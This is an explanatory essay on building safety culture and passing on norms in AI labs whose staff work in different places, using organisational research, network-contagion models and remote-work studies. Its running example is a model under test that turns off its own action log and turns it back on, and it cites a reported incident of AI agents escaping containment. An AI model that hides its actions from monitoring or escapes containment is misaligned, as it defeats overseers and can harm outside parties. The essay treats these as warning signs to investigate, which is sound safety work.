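# Safety culture and shared values in AI labs whose staff work in different places

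## What is safety culture, and why is it hard to build in an AI lab?

Safety culture is the set of shared values, assumptions and habits that determine how much attention an organisation gives to safety. The term comes from the nuclear industry. An advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) coined it in a report on the 1986 reactor explosion at the Chernobyl plant in Soviet Ukraine. The group's fuller account, the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991), defines it as the characteristics and attitudes, in organisations and individuals, that make nuclear safety an overriding priority, so that safety issues "receive the attention warranted by their significance". ICRPaedia's *Safety culture* (2019) reproduces a 2016 version that is almost the same but no longer mentions nuclear plants. RSSB's *What is safety culture?*, a page from Britain's rail safety body, lists several other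 definitions, including "the way we do things around here".

Soviet officials at first put almost all the blame for the Chernobyl accident on the operators, and the IAEA group relied on their account in its 1986 report. In 1992 the group shifted much of the blame to the reactor's design and weak regulation, and it found a deficient safety culture across the whole Soviet nuclear industry. Many of the right requirements had been in the regulations, but nobody enforced them. A Soviet commission judged the operators no better and no worse than staff at other plants. An accident at a similar reactor in Leningrad in 1975 had exposed major weaknesses in the type, but the staff at Chernobyl did not know what had happened there or why. The fault in the control rods came to light at the Ignalina plant in 1983, and nobody corrected it.

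In the case that gave safety culture its name, part of the problem was that sites did not learn from one another. Many AI companies face a similar difficulty because they employ people in several cities or at home. Colleagues teach one another much of a safety culture by example and correction, and distance changes how often they can do this. Most research on safety culture comes from hazardous industries such as nuclear power and aviation, and writers on AI labs have so far mostly drawn analogies to those industries.

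### One launch decision

Imagine an engineer at an AI lab running the last safety tests on a model that goes on sale on Thursday. In one run out of four hundred, the model switches off the log that records its actions, finishes its task correctly, and switches the log back on. Every score on the launch checklist is above the pass mark. The engineer has to decide whether to ask for a delay.

The written checklist allows the launch to go ahead. What the engineer does next depends more on norms, the unwritten rules that members of a group expect one another to follow. In one team, everybody would expect the engineer to message the head of safety within the hour, while in another, holding up a release over one run in four hundred would look naive. The IAEA group held that good procedures are not enough if people follow them mechanically, and its description of a prudent worker includes "stopping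 and thinking if a problem arises". *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) applies the idea to AI developers, whose staff have to internalise safety practices and see safety as a goal of their work instead of a limit on it.

Safety climate is narrower than safety culture. It is what staff say in surveys about how much priority safety gets in practice. For example, engineers might say that management would accept a delay for safety reasons, but one bad quarter could change their answers. Culture changes more slowly. Bisbey et al. (2019), in *Safety culture*, describe it as relatively stable and formed gradually, under influences at several levels of an organisation.

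Safety values also differ from wider ethical ones. The engineer may object to the lab's military customers or to how it gathered its training data, and many colleagues may disagree. People on both sides can still want the missing log explained before Thursday, because their views on those issues don't determine whether an odd run deserves a day's investigation.

In *National and Occupational Culture Factors in Safety Culture* (2014), the organisational psychologist Edgar Schein separated culture into three levels. The surface level is visible practices, such as checklists and the way people talk in meetings. The second is the values that the organisation states, such as "safety comes first" on a careers page. The deepest is the assumptions that members take for granted and seldom put into words. In an AI lab, one such assumption might be that good engineers ship on time. Schein advises looking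 for conflicts between practice and stated values, then asking what drives the practice (quoted in nuclearsafety.info's *Nuclear Safety Culture*).

One of Schein's colleagues asks groups of workers what the important rules are, whether it is ever all right to break them, and why. The third answer is the useful one. In New York, for example, workers in manholes left off their safety glasses on a hot day because the glasses steamed up and they could not see their work. Schein also doubted that a whole organisation has a single safety culture. He thought that any group with enough shared history has its own culture, and that executives, designers and operators each bring their own assumptions about danger. An office with its own history could presumably have its own assumptions too.

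Psychological safety is a team's shared belief that its members can admit errors or raise concerns without punishment. It affects whether people speak up, which means taking a concern, doubt or error to someone who can act on it. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, an article on what AI developers could learn from past disasters, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) say psychological safety determines whether a team discusses a hazard that someone has spotted. They argue that whether anyone spots the hazard depends on how varied the team's backgrounds and roles are. They concede that research on diverse teams has measured profit and productivity more often than safety.

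Normalisation of deviance is the gradual acceptance of departures from a safety rule because nothing has yet gone wrong. The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the idea in her study of the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*. Suppose the lab's previous two models each produced a run like this one and caused no trouble after release. By the third model, the team has a nickname for the behaviour and a standard sentence about it in the report. Each decision looked reasonable compared with the one before, so the team came to accept the behaviour without anyone lying or weighing harm against revenue.

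High-reliability organisations sustain strong safety records even though they know that some of their equipment is unreliable. According to Kroll and colleagues, they treat small irregularities as information about the whole system, value maintenance as well as novelty, and spread responsibility for safety widely while making clear who decides. After a failure, they look for what to repair before they look for someone to blame. In such an organisation, someone would be responsible for the odd run and have a deadline by the end of the day, whether or not the launch went ahead.

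### Four ways of working apart

A distributed team is one whose members work from different offices, cities or homes, and that covers at least four situations.

In a lab with several offices, the engineer sits among colleagues, but the people who approve launches may work in another building, where people have different habits. In a hybrid lab, where staff work some days in an office and some elsewhere, the engineer knows the head of safety in person, but their chances to talk face to face depend largely on whether they come in on the same days. In a fully remote company, nobody overhears anything, so others learn about the odd run only if someone mentions it in a call or a written message.

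Working far apart is different from working in distant time zones. London and Cape Town are thousands of miles apart but share most of a working day. London and San Francisco share only about an hour, so an engineer in London who asks San Francisco a question at ten in the morning doesn't get an answer until evening. Companies often combine different working arrangements, and a finding about one may not hold for another. For example, staff who meet every Tuesday can use that meeting to resolve problems, an option that staff eight hours apart don't have.

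### Why AI resists a safety culture

*Building a Culture of Safety for AI* (2023), by the AI policy researcher David Manheim, explains why the safety practices of older industries do not transfer easily to AI. A safety culture usually depends on agreement about the risks, and people in AI disagree about them. For example, an engineer may notice a test run in which a model seems to hide its actions. A colleague who fears that models will learn to deceive their makers would consider this one of the worst results a test could produce, while a colleague who worries about biased medical software may see a logging bug.

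The literature is divided in the same way. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* calls for a safety culture to prevent catastrophe. Kroll and colleagues also want stronger safety practice, but they reject the idea of AI as a disaster in itself and think such talk draws attention away from systems already in use. One of their examples is a model that allocated health care in the United States. It used past spending as a stand-in for illness, so it underestimated the needs of Black patients, on whom less money had been spent for the same conditions.

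Manheim also argues that people stay alert to a danger when they meet it often or when a failure would injure them, as a crash would injure a pilot. Most of the harms that people fear from AI are rare, lie in the future, or fall on strangers, and an engineer who ignores an unusual run will very probably suffer nothing for it. Other industries also maintain their safety cultures through checklists and drills, which suit present and familiar dangers, but for many AI risks staff have nothing comparable to practise.

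Safety culture is also hard to build because AI labs took their norms from universities, where few researchers consider harm from their own work and openness is a virtue, and from start-ups that wanted to "move fast and break things". Cultures are hard to change once formed. Manheim added that AI companies, unlike airlines or hospitals, were not putting safety ahead of profit or hiring people who cared about safety culture.

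Some of this is now out of date, because AI developers have incidents of their own to study. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI's report on a July 2026 incident in which AI agents under evaluation escaped their containment and compromised another organisation's live systems. (An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools, with limited supervision.) The harm was real and recent, but it again fell on someone other than the developer.

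The point about routines looks weaker still, because software companies already practice responding to failures. In site reliability engineering, the discipline that keeps large internet services running, staff rehearse disasters and write up what went wrong after real ones. AI labs could adopt this method immediately, but they would face Manheim's first difficulty again, because they would struggle to agree on which dangers to rehearse.

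His complaint about profit has held up better. *From Silos to Systems* (2024), which applies a hazard analysis from engineering to AI products, includes a scenario very like the engineer's, in which a safety filter turns out badly because the analyst had too little time to review the dataset before launch. In a real case from 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The press focused on the test driver, who had been looking at her phone. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) recounts that federal investigators named her conduct as the probable cause but also faulted the company's risk assessment and its supervision of drivers, and attributed these failings to an "inadequate safety culture".

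### Drift with every box ticked

Barkett and colleagues argue that a lab could overcome the difficulties Manheim lists, build safety teams, write policies and run evaluations, and still drift towards catastrophe. It could do so while completing every safety process, because the drift happens through those processes. They name four mechanisms, all of which fit the engineer's week.

- *Production pressure* reverses the burden of proof. A team that once had to show the model was safe now waits for the engineer to show that it is unsafe, and the engineer has one run in four hundred.
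- *False assurance from prior success* makes the tests look better than they are. Earlier models passed them and did no visible harm after release, so the lab trusts both the models and the tests.
- *Structural secrecy* needs nobody to hide anything. The odd run is on page 60 of the safety team's report, and the executive who approves the launch reads a summary.
- *Erosion of independent oversight* leaves the lab to mark its own work. It wrote the safety policy, chose the tests and enforces the result.

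The evidence for this comes from outside AI. Barkett and colleagues draw the mechanisms from the *Challenger* launch, the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. They also cite a review of 33 studies in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, health care and rail, which found the same dynamics in every industry. Dobbe cites the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen, who similarly found that defences tend to decay when pressure to cut costs dominates. Rasmussen thought this decay was predictable and therefore manageable.

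Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that their three central cases cannot show how often drift leads to catastrophe, because all three ended in disaster and they did not include organisations that worked under the same pressure without an accident. They have less evidence about AI labs. They point to safety researchers who resigned publicly, revised safety policies, and models that behave worse in use than their test scores suggest, but they admit that all of this would also fit labs that are learning under difficult conditions.

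Barkett and colleagues suggest that researchers could find out whether a lab is learning or normalising deviance by comparing successive versions of its safety policy and recording what came just before each change. Revisions should follow new safety findings if the lab is learning, and competitors' moves if it is normalising deviance. They leave that work to others, so their claim about AI labs is still a plausible but untested hypothesis.

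### Culture cannot be installed

Kroll and colleagues argue that culture shapes which safety actions people can think of, understand and defend, but does not carry out those actions. They warn against treating it as an operating system or another part to fit, even though a better culture looks like the natural remedy for a lab that drifts while following its own procedures. In a good culture, a junior pilot can overrule a senior one, but the decision stands only if the organisation has already decided to accept a short-term loss to avoid a larger one.

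Even on the most open team in the industry, the engineer might report the unusual run on Tuesday, be thanked warmly by everybody, and still see the model go on sale on Thursday.

In support, Kroll and colleagues cite experiments on teams, which found that appointing a devil's advocate has limited effect if the dissent is insincere or the others treat it as a formality. Safety forms can also become a formality if a lab fills them in perfectly but doesn't use them in any decision.

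The operating-system comparison comes from the sociologist Susan Silbey's *Taming Prometheus* (2009). Silbey found that writers treated safety culture either as an attitude that causes or prevents accidents, or as something managers can engineer. She thinks both views are wrong, because culture emerges from what people do and nobody can use it as a tool against accidents. She also argues that talk of culture hides conflicts of interest and differences in power, and often ends by making the lowest-ranking workers responsible.

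The term's history partly supports her, because it first appeared in a report that relied heavily on the Soviet case against the operators. But six years later the same advisory group shifted the blame to people above the operators, and its 1991 text places heavy demands on senior management, including enough staff to work without haste and rewards that do not depend on output alone. Her criticism applies more to companies' later versions of the idea than to the group's own version.

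Kroll and colleagues do think organisations can bind themselves in advance, as they do in site reliability engineering. Managers in that field agree on an "error budget", the amount of failure a service is allowed over a period. Once the service has used it up, the company delays new features. Leaders can often override the limit, but doing so is deliberately difficult and leads to a written review. The method works because leaders commit to the limit before any particular launch is at stake, and because outages cost the company itself money. Where caution is against a firm's interests even in the long run, Kroll and colleagues expect that only outside pressure, such as regulation, will make the firm keep its commitments.

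### What each side would have a lab do

Barkett and colleagues would start by changing the lab's reporting lines. An engineer who objected to a launch would do so in writing, get a written answer, and report the objection through a line separate from the managers who want to launch. A safety body outside the management chain could stop the release, and those managers could not overrule it. The lab would also report its safety findings to outsiders. Each new model would need its own evidence of safety, and earlier launches could serve as precedent but not as proof. Before release, the team would hold a premortem, in which people assume the project has failed and work out how. Training would teach staff to recognise normalisation of deviance by name.

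Kroll and colleagues would accept much of that, including the premortem, but they would distrust any item that a lab adopted on its own. Above all, they want the lab to agree beforehand which concerns are decisive. If the lab has already agreed not to ship a model that tampers with its log until somebody explains the tampering, the engineer doesn't have to argue for a delay on Thursday. Critics inside the lab would also need independence, access to information, protection from retaliation and some influence on the outcome.

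Manheim's proposals address a different problem, the lack of safety routines. He suggests analysing risks in advance, red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a system fail) and auditing. He expects audits to help most in companies that already care about safety.

The sources disagree more sharply about whether an outsider can grade a safety culture. *Affirmative safety* (2024) suggests that developers of high-risk AI might have to give evidence of their safety culture, or score well enough in an independent assessment modeled on the IAEA's reviews of nuclear sites. Kroll and colleagues think a required score would tempt firms to produce the signs of a culture without the substance. The IAEA's own guidance acknowledges that thorough checks of equipment, documents and procedures would not necessarily reveal how strong a safety culture is. The forum post *carefully bootstrapped alignment is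 organizationally hard*, written from closer to the labs, argues that staff learn to ignore rules that make no sense to them, and that restrictions for their own sake do not build a culture from within.

The National Academies' *Safety Culture* (2024), a chapter on commercial aviation, suggests why an organisation need not choose between procedures and culture. In theory, a strong culture improves how it manages safety, and managing safety helps the culture mature in turn. When a lab's staff are scattered, procedures are easier to share than culture. Head office can email a stop rule and an objection form to a new office, but the engineer there still has to find the missing log odd and believe that colleagues would expect a question about it. People mostly learn that sort of judgement from one another.

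## How does a norm pass from one colleague to another?

Newcomers learn an organisation's norms and values through a process called socialisation, and colleagues do much of the teaching without meaning to.

Leaders play an outsized part in passing on norms. In *Organizational Culture* (1990), Schein lists five primary "embedding mechanisms" through which leaders instill their own assumptions in a group: what they pay attention to and measure, how they react to crises, the example and coaching they give, what they reward, and whom they hire, promote and push out. *Embedding Mechanisms*, a summary of his 2010 version, adds how they allocate resources. Stories, procedures, office layout and written creeds are secondary mechanisms, which support the culture only when they are consistent with the primary ones. For example, a careers page that promises "safety comes first" does little if the head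 of product visibly resents every delay.

### What a newcomer picks up, and how

Hiring comes first. Schein observes that an organisation looks for recruits who already hold the "right" assumptions, because they need less teaching. Columbia Business School describes research by Wei Cai on selection systems, which help companies find and hire people who share their values. Interviewers can assess this by video. But an interview mostly shows what a candidate believes, and someone who sincerely cares about AI risk may still not know that this team investigates even one odd run in four hundred.

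A newcomer learns a norm by watching colleagues. Suppose a senior colleague stops halfway through a page of test results, scrolls back, swears quietly and walks over to somebody else's desk. The newcomer now knows what sort of result is worth getting up for, though nobody has explained it. This depends on people seeing each other at work. A newcomer in another city sees the finished report but not how the colleague reacted to the results.

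Schein notes that some organisations give newcomers a role model to follow, as in an apprenticeship, while others deliberately withhold one and leave them to work things out alone. A remote newcomer without a mentor may be left alone in this way by accident. Schein hypothesised that role models, together with formal and staged training, tend to produce conformity, while looser methods produce more inventive staff. A lab presumably wants some conformity and some inventiveness. He also describes a type of employee who accepts a culture's central assumptions but rejects its peripheral ones, and such employees would suit a safety team well.

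*Correction* requires somebody to see the work, but they don't necessarily have to see the person doing it. Suppose the newcomer files the missing log under "known glitch, no action", and a reviewer replies that the team doesn't call a glitch known until it knows the cause. A written comment works about as well as a conversation here. It may work better if it's in a thread that the whole team reads, because five other people also learn the rule.

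*Stories* of past incidents are also easy to share in writing, but readers can misunderstand them. Schein warns that the lesson of a story is unclear to anyone who doesn't know the assumptions behind it. For example, an engineer might hold up a launch for two weeks over a bug that turns out to be harmless. Staff in one office might tell the story to praise her, while staff in another tell it to explain a new rule about launch dates. A newcomer who reads only the facts could draw either lesson.

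The last channel is seeing what leaders reward or ignore, and it works fastest in a crisis. Schein gives an example from training groups. A member attacks the leader, the leader hits back, the others stay silent or approve, and the member apologises. Within moments, the group has begun to form a norm against attacking the leader. This happens quickly because tension is high and everyone sees the exchange. At the lab, the equivalent is a launch meeting in which the engineer asks for a delay and an executive sighs. Everyone in the room learns from the sigh how such requests are received, but staff at the other office read only "launch date confirmed" in the minutes.

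The National Research Council's *Enhancing Organizational Performance* (1997) describes how Dan Daniels took over a failing Lockheed aircraft plant in 1979, where fear kept people from passing on the information needed to fix problems. He sent every employee a memo with his philosophy, but he expected them to read more into his actions than his words, so he then walked around the plant and talked to people, who were reluctant at first. He fired a manager who would not stop bullying staff and replaced another who would not give accurate information. Two years later the plant was on schedule and under budget, though the Council cautions that nobody knows exactly how much the culture contributed. In a lab with several offices, staff at a distant site would hear about a dismissal within the hour, but they would miss the manager's walks and conversations.

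Hiring, promotions, stories and written corrections therefore still mostly work as ways to pass on norms when staff are in different places. Unless someone finds a substitute, though, staff lose the chance to watch colleagues and see how a leader reacts, which are the best ways to learn what people assume but seldom write down.

### Growth, turnover and the supply of veterans

All of this assumes that some colleagues already know the norm. In *Keeping the Faith* (1991), the organisation researchers J. Richard Harrison and Glenn Carroll used a computer simulation to study how a firm's culture changes as people join and leave. Each simulated employee has a score for how closely they fit the culture that management wants, and three processes change the scores across the firm.

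- *Recruitment* adds people whose scores vary around an average. A choosy firm draws from a higher average.
- *Socialisation* moves each person's score over time, under the influence of management and co-workers. It moves newcomers most, because people become harder to influence the longer they stay.
- *Departure* removes people, and those who fit badly are more likely to leave.

The simulated cultures usually settled at a stable level even though the individuals kept changing. Surprisingly, fast growth and high turnover could make a culture more stable under some conditions, because newcomers are easy to influence and people who never fitted in are more likely to leave. Harrison and Carroll extended the model in their book *Culture and Demography in Organizations* (2006) and also applied it to mergers. Their results suggested that a merged firm could unify its culture by making it clear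 to some employees that they did not fit. Carroll told Stanford Graduate School of Business (2006) that this result "should be treated with caution" because it rests on specific assumptions in a theoretical model.

Data from a real firm support some of the model's assumptions. In *Enculturation Trajectories*, Srivastava, Goldberg and colleagues (2018) analysed 10.24 million internal emails that 601 employees of a mid-sized American technology company exchanged over five years. They measured how closely each person's language matched that of their colleagues, and how the match changed. Employees who adapted slowly in their first six months were more likely to lose their jobs, while those who adapted and later drifted away from their colleagues' language were more likely to resign. The firm's staff were therefore filtered by fit, through both dismissals and resignations. However, the study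 measured only language, and someone can write like a colleague without sharing the colleague's values.

The filter works whether a lab's norms are good or bad. In a lab where the real norm is to ship on time, it would gradually remove the people who keep asking about odd runs. Bad habits can also spread through contact between colleagues, as a study of financial advisers found for misconduct.

How much work socialisation has to do depends on how many newcomers there are. Suppose a lab starts the year with $N$ staff, 10% of them leave, and headcount doubles, as it has at some AI labs. The lab keeps $0.9N$ of the original staff and must hire $1.1N$ to reach $2N$. If all the new hires stay, the share who have been there less than a year is

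$$\frac{1.1N}{2N} = 55\%.$$

If the lab had only replaced the people who left, newcomers would have made up 10% of its staff. Instead, they now outnumber veterans.

If veterans average 0.8 and recruits 0.5 on scores like those in the simulation, the lab's average falls from 0.8 to about 0.64 before any socialisation. It recovers to 0.72 if the veterans bring the recruits halfway to their level. If the lab instead hires people who already average 0.7, its average is almost 0.75 without any socialisation. A lab that doubles in a year would therefore benefit from hiring selectively, but that is when it has the least time to do so, and it is hard to test in an interview whether someone habitually investigates odd runs.

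Harrison and Carroll's reassuring result about growth also depends on someone being able to influence the newcomers. In a later version of the model, in Carroll and Harrison's *The dynamics of cultural influence networks*, every member can influence every other, and the strength of each tie changes according to how similar the two people are. That is a fair description of a lab in one building, but in a lab with offices in three cities, many of those ties would start out close to zero. If ties grow with similarity, each office could well develop its own culture. This would fit Schein's view that organisations naturally form geographical subcultures as they grow.

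### Why one example may not be enough

A person can learn of a launch delay from a single colleague. Researchers call this kind of spread a simple contagion because, as with a disease, one contact is usually enough. But asking for a delay has a downside, and a newcomer who has seen only one colleague do it may conclude that the colleague is eccentric. In a complex contagion, people adopt a behaviour only after seeing several others do it.

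Simple contagions spread fastest through long ties, which link people whose friends do not know one another, because these ties reach people who have not already heard. A complex contagion can stall on such ties and may do better in a clustered network, where a person's contacts know each other and several of them can set the same example.

Centola (2010), in *The Spread of Behavior in an Online Social Network Experiment*, tested how a behaviour spreads among 1,528 people recruited from health websites. Each person made an anonymous profile and got a fixed set of six or eight "health buddies", depending on the trial. Centola randomly assigned people to one of two networks. In the clustered network, a person's buddies were often buddies of each other. In the random network, he rewired the links so that they mostly were not, but kept the number of buddies per person the same. The behaviour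 was registering for a health forum that nobody outside the experiment could know about. In each network, the spread began with one randomly chosen "seed", and whenever someone registered, their buddies were told by email. Centola ran six pairs of networks for three weeks each.

On average, the behaviour reached 53.77% of people in the clustered networks and 38.26% in the random ones, and it spread more than four times as fast in the clustered networks. Centola's Network Dynamics Group reports in *Spreading Behavior Online* that the clustered network did better in every trial. People were significantly more likely to register after a second email than after only one. A third email had a somewhat smaller effect, and further emails had no significant effect, perhaps because few people received that many.

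A safety norm has to last after someone adopts it, so what people did after registering matters more here than registration itself. Fewer than 15% of those who registered after one email ever came back to the forum, compared with over 30% of those who had received two and 40% of those who had received three. These comparisons are not randomised, and people who waited for a second email may have differed from those who joined at the first, but the results suggest that reinforcement affects commitment as well as adoption.

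Registering for a website takes very little effort. Centola expected harder behaviours to need more reinforcement and so to depend even more on clustering. Later work has made that look doubtful. *Coevolution spreading in complex networks* (2019), a review, reports that when Lü and colleagues tested the experiment's robustness, random ties tended to work better in larger networks.

*Diffusion of complex contagions is shaped by a trade-off between reach and reinforcement* (Wan, Riedl and Lazer, 2024) poses the more serious challenge. Under the strict rule, nobody acts until they have seen enough others act. In this paper's simulations, each exposure instead persuades a person with probability $p_1$ while they have seen only a few adopters, and with a higher probability $p_2$ once they have seen a threshold number. A contagion is simple when $p_1 = p_2$. Random ties reach more people and clustered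 ties reinforce more strongly, so which network spreads a behaviour better depends on the two probabilities.

Clustering helped less often than the earlier theory implied. Even in the most favourable setting, behaviours reached more people in clustered networks than in random ones, by at least 5% of the population, in only 22% of the combinations that Wan and colleagues tried. This happened only when $p_2$ was nearly twice $p_1$ or more, and studies of real peer influence seldom find a ratio above two. Raising the threshold, which is how the model represents a more demanding behaviour, shrank the advantage further. Clustering helped most when $p_1$ was close to zero, so that almost nobody adopted the behaviour after a single example.

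How a norm spreads in a lab probably depends on the norm. Posting an odd result in a shared channel takes little effort, and one colleague's example may persuade a fair number of people to do it. If so, a few working relationships between offices could spread the habit. But very few newcomers would try to stop a launch because they had once heard of somebody doing so. A norm like that could be well established in the office where it started and absent from another, even if the two offices exchange news every day.

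### Ten colleagues or four

In the lab that doubled in size, veterans are 45% of the staff. If two-thirds of them visibly follow the norm of investigating odd runs, and no newcomer does yet, 30% of all staff visibly follow it.

Let a newcomer observe $n$ colleagues, each of whom is a follower with probability $p = 0.3$. The chance of seeing exactly $j$ followers is given by the binomial formula,

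$$P(X=j) = \binom{n}{j}p^j(1-p)^{n-j}.$$

If one follower is enough, the newcomer misses out only by seeing none, so the chance of success is $1-(1-p)^n$. If the newcomer must see at least two, the chance of seeing exactly one has to come off as well:

$$P(X\ge 2) = 1-(1-p)^n-np(1-p)^{n-1}.$$

With ten colleagues this is $1 - 0.028 - 0.121 = 0.85$. With four it is $1 - 0.240 - 0.412 = 0.35$.

| | Observes ten colleagues | Observes four colleagues |
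|---|---|---|
| One follower is enough | 0.97 | 0.76 |
| Needs at least two followers | 0.85 | 0.35 |

Losing six contacts cuts the newcomer's chance of hearing a piece of news by about a fifth, but it cuts the chance of picking up the norm by nearly three-fifths. A lab could easily miss the harm to its norms, because everybody in the remote office would still seem well informed.

The damage is worst while a norm is new. If 60% of staff followed it, the newcomer with four contacts would see at least two followers with probability 0.82. Returning that probability to 0.85 would require about 63% of staff to be visible followers, roughly double the original share.

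Strictly requiring two followers overstates the gap somewhat. Under Wan and colleagues' rule, suppose the first follower persuades the newcomer with probability 0.4 and each later one with probability 0.6. The newcomer then adopts the norm with probability 0.81 after observing ten colleagues and 0.44 after observing four. This drop is smaller than the one in the table, but still much larger than the drop for news that anyone passes on reliably.

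The example also assumes that contacts are random and independent, and in a real lab they are neither. People sit with their own team, and teammates tend to be alike. In the extreme case, everyone in 30% of teams follows the norm, no one in the other teams does, and the newcomer sees only teammates. The chance of seeing two followers is then 0.30, whether the team has ten people or four. The result in that lab depends on which team the newcomer joins, and a few contacts outside it would matter more than many within it. Remote work may reduce those outside contacts, as a study of Microsoft's staff found when the company sent everyone home.

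### Putting the example in writing

If the trouble is that newcomers no longer see enough people following the norm, a lab could make followers visible in another way, such as an open log in which engineers record each odd run, who looked into it and what they found. Anyone logged as having looked into an odd run already follows the norm. If a log entry persuades as well as seeing a person does, then for a newcomer with four contacts, an entry by one colleague elsewhere would raise the chance of seeing two followers from 0.35 to 0.76, and entries by two such colleagues would make it certain.

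Centola's experiment offers some support for that condition. His participants never met or spoke, and did not know who their buddies were. All the reinforcement came from automatic emails, and it still worked, at least for a behaviour that took very little effort. Factories have used visible records for longer. The National Research Council describes NUMMI, a joint venture of General Motors and Toyota that took over one of GM's worst American plants in 1984 and hung defect records on the wall where each team worked. Anyone walking past could see that the team recorded defects. But NUMMI changed much else at the same time, from the canteen to the way it made decisions, so nobody can isolate the effect of the records.

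A record also lasts, whereas a glance across the office is over in a second. The model built by Wan and colleagues gives an idea of how much this could matter. When people connect at random, a behaviour takes off once the chance that a single exposure persuades somebody exceeds

$$p_1^* = 1-\left(1-\frac{1}{k-1}\right)^{1/T},$$

where $k$ is the number of contacts each person has and $T$ is the number of rounds for which an adopter goes on influencing them. At this level each adopter persuades, on average, one further person. With ten contacts and one round, the required chance is 0.11. With four contacts it rises to 0.33, but if each example stays visible for five rounds, it falls to 0.08. Four contacts with a lasting example would thus do slightly better than ten with a fleeting one. The formula is generous to logs, because it counts each round as a fresh chance to persuade, and few people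 reread an old entry five times.

A log could mislead newcomers too. It contains only the odd runs that somebody reported, so it can make the norm of reporting them look more common than it is. That may help the norm spread, until newcomers meet the colleagues who never write in the log. Written entries also lack the tone of voice from which a newcomer in the office could judge how seriously to take a report. If engineers fill in the log because a manager counts the entries, readers will learn that the lab cares about how many entries they write.

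A written record helps only if somebody reads it. One of Schein's cases is a century-old European chemical company where an outside consultant left memos in one department, with instructions to give them to others. The memos almost never arrived. Managers there regarded each person's job as private territory, and thought that sending a colleague unrequested information was an intrusion. In a lab with similar habits, the London staff could keep an excellent log of odd runs that nobody in San Francisco read.

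## What does remote and hybrid work do to contact and feedback?

Several studies have measured what happens when colleagues stop sharing an office. They cover software engineers, travel-company staff and students, but no AI labs, and none set out to measure safety norms. They did measure how often people work with other groups and how often they correct one another, two ways that norms spread. Full-time remote work reduced contact between groups, and engineers who sat apart from their teams got less feedback. Working from home two days a week did no visible harm in a large randomised trial, but the trial left out new recruits, who seem to lose the most from working apart.

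### Fewer bridges at Microsoft

In March 2020 Microsoft told its staff to work from home. *The effects of remote work on collaboration among information workers* (Yang, Holtz and colleagues, 2021) tracks how the contacts of 61,182 of its US employees changed over the first half of 2020, using their emails, calendars, messages, calls and working hours. The data leave out senior leaders and teams that handle especially sensitive material. In an AI lab, those groups would probably include many of the people who decide on launches.

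The pandemic also closed schools and put people under stress, so a before-and-after comparison would have mixed those effects with the effects of remote work. To separate them, the researchers used employees who had worked from home all along, about 18% of the total according to Holtz's brief *The Effects of Remote Work* (2021). The pandemic changed these employees' lives without changing where they worked.

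They did feel one effect of the new policy, though, because many of their colleagues had just gone home. The study therefore estimated two effects separately. Let $a$ be the effect of going home oneself, $b$ the effect of one's colleagues going home, and $c$ the effect of the pandemic. In simplified form, a person who left the office together with all their colleagues changed by $a+b+c$, while a person who was already at home, with colleagues who were too, changed only by $c$. The difference,

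$$(a+b+c)-c=a+b,$$

is the effect of the whole firm going remote. It is correct only if the pandemic affected both groups in the same way. Their trends had run in parallel before March, which supports this, but people who choose to work from home may also cope differently with a lockdown.

*The Future of Information Work*, an article on the same research, reports most of the results below. A bridging tie is a working relationship that connects two groups with few other links between them, and a weak tie is one between people who seldom work together.

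| What the study measured | Effect of firm-wide remote work |
|---|---|
| Number of business groups a person had contact with | −7% |
| Share of collaboration time spent with other business groups | −26% |
| Number of bridging ties | −9% |
| Share of collaboration time spent on bridging ties | −41% |
| Share of collaboration time spent on weak ties | −32% |
| Total hours in meetings and calls | −5% |

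Most bridging ties survived, but people spent much less time on them. An engineer who had spent five hours a week with such contacts would now spend about three, if total collaboration time stayed the same. That is plenty for passing on news, but it may be too little for a complex contagion, such as the habit of asking for a launch delay, which people pick up only after seeing several examples. Groups also added connections among their own members, and people took on fewer new collaborators and dropped fewer old ones.

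Total time in meetings and calls also fell, even though unscheduled calls increased, and people sent more emails and instant messages instead. Yang and colleagues conclude that the pandemic, not remote work, caused the extra meetings that many people remember from 2020. They also found that many of the effects came as much from colleagues being at home as from being at home oneself. An engineer who commutes to an empty office would therefore regain only part of the contact lost by working from home.

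The study by Yang and colleagues counted contacts and hours but did not measure values, safety or whether anybody raised a concern. Its data end about three months after staff started working from home, and Yang and colleagues warn that effects on company culture could take years to measure.

### Code review and a ten-minute walk

Engineers learn a team's norms more directly through code review, in which colleagues read their changes and comment on particular lines before the changes go into a live product. Most comments are about ordinary matters such as how a function works, but a reviewer can also ask why a test ignores gaps in the log. The author then learns that the team cares about such gaps, at a time when they have to act on it. A manager at the company in the next study told senior engineers to give reasons for the changes they suggest. Newcomers learn the principle behind a correction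 from those reasons.

*The Power of Proximity to Coworkers* (Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais, 2023) studies software engineers at a large American online retailer. The latest revision, from June 2026, follows the company from 2019 to 2024. Its headquarters had two buildings about ten minutes' walk apart. Some teams sat together in one building, and others were split between the two, often because a new recruit had joined when there was no free desk near the team. When the offices closed in 2020, teammates were equally distant on both kinds of team. If sitting together had caused the extra feedback on the one-building teams, the gap in feedback between the two kinds should then have shrunk.

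The study covered 1,055 engineers, who made 29,809 changes to the main code and received 174,014 comments on them. While the offices were open, engineers whose whole team sat in one building received 23.9% more comments per change than those on split teams. After the offices closed, the gap fell to 7.1%. Comparing each engineer with themselves over time, the researchers estimate that losing proximity cut feedback by 18.3%, or about one and a half comments per change.

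The whole difference in feedback came from teammates. The closure changed every engineer's distance from other teams about equally, and feedback from those teams showed no such pattern. The one-building teams therefore probably didn't just have projects that needed more comments. The researchers also trained a model on outside engineers' ratings of comment quality. The number of comments that the model rated as helpful, well reasoned or likely to change the code fell by 21–23%, more than the number of comments overall.

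Written comments may teach a norm as well as spoken ones, but colleagues who sit apart write fewer comments. Emanuel and colleagues think people find it easier to ask someone they see in person for feedback. Engineers on one-building teams asked 48.4% more follow-up questions while the offices were open, and about half of the extra feedback came through such exchanges. At Microsoft, emails and messages increased when staff went home. The two findings are compatible if remote colleagues send more messages but discuss each other's work in less depth, though neither study tested that.

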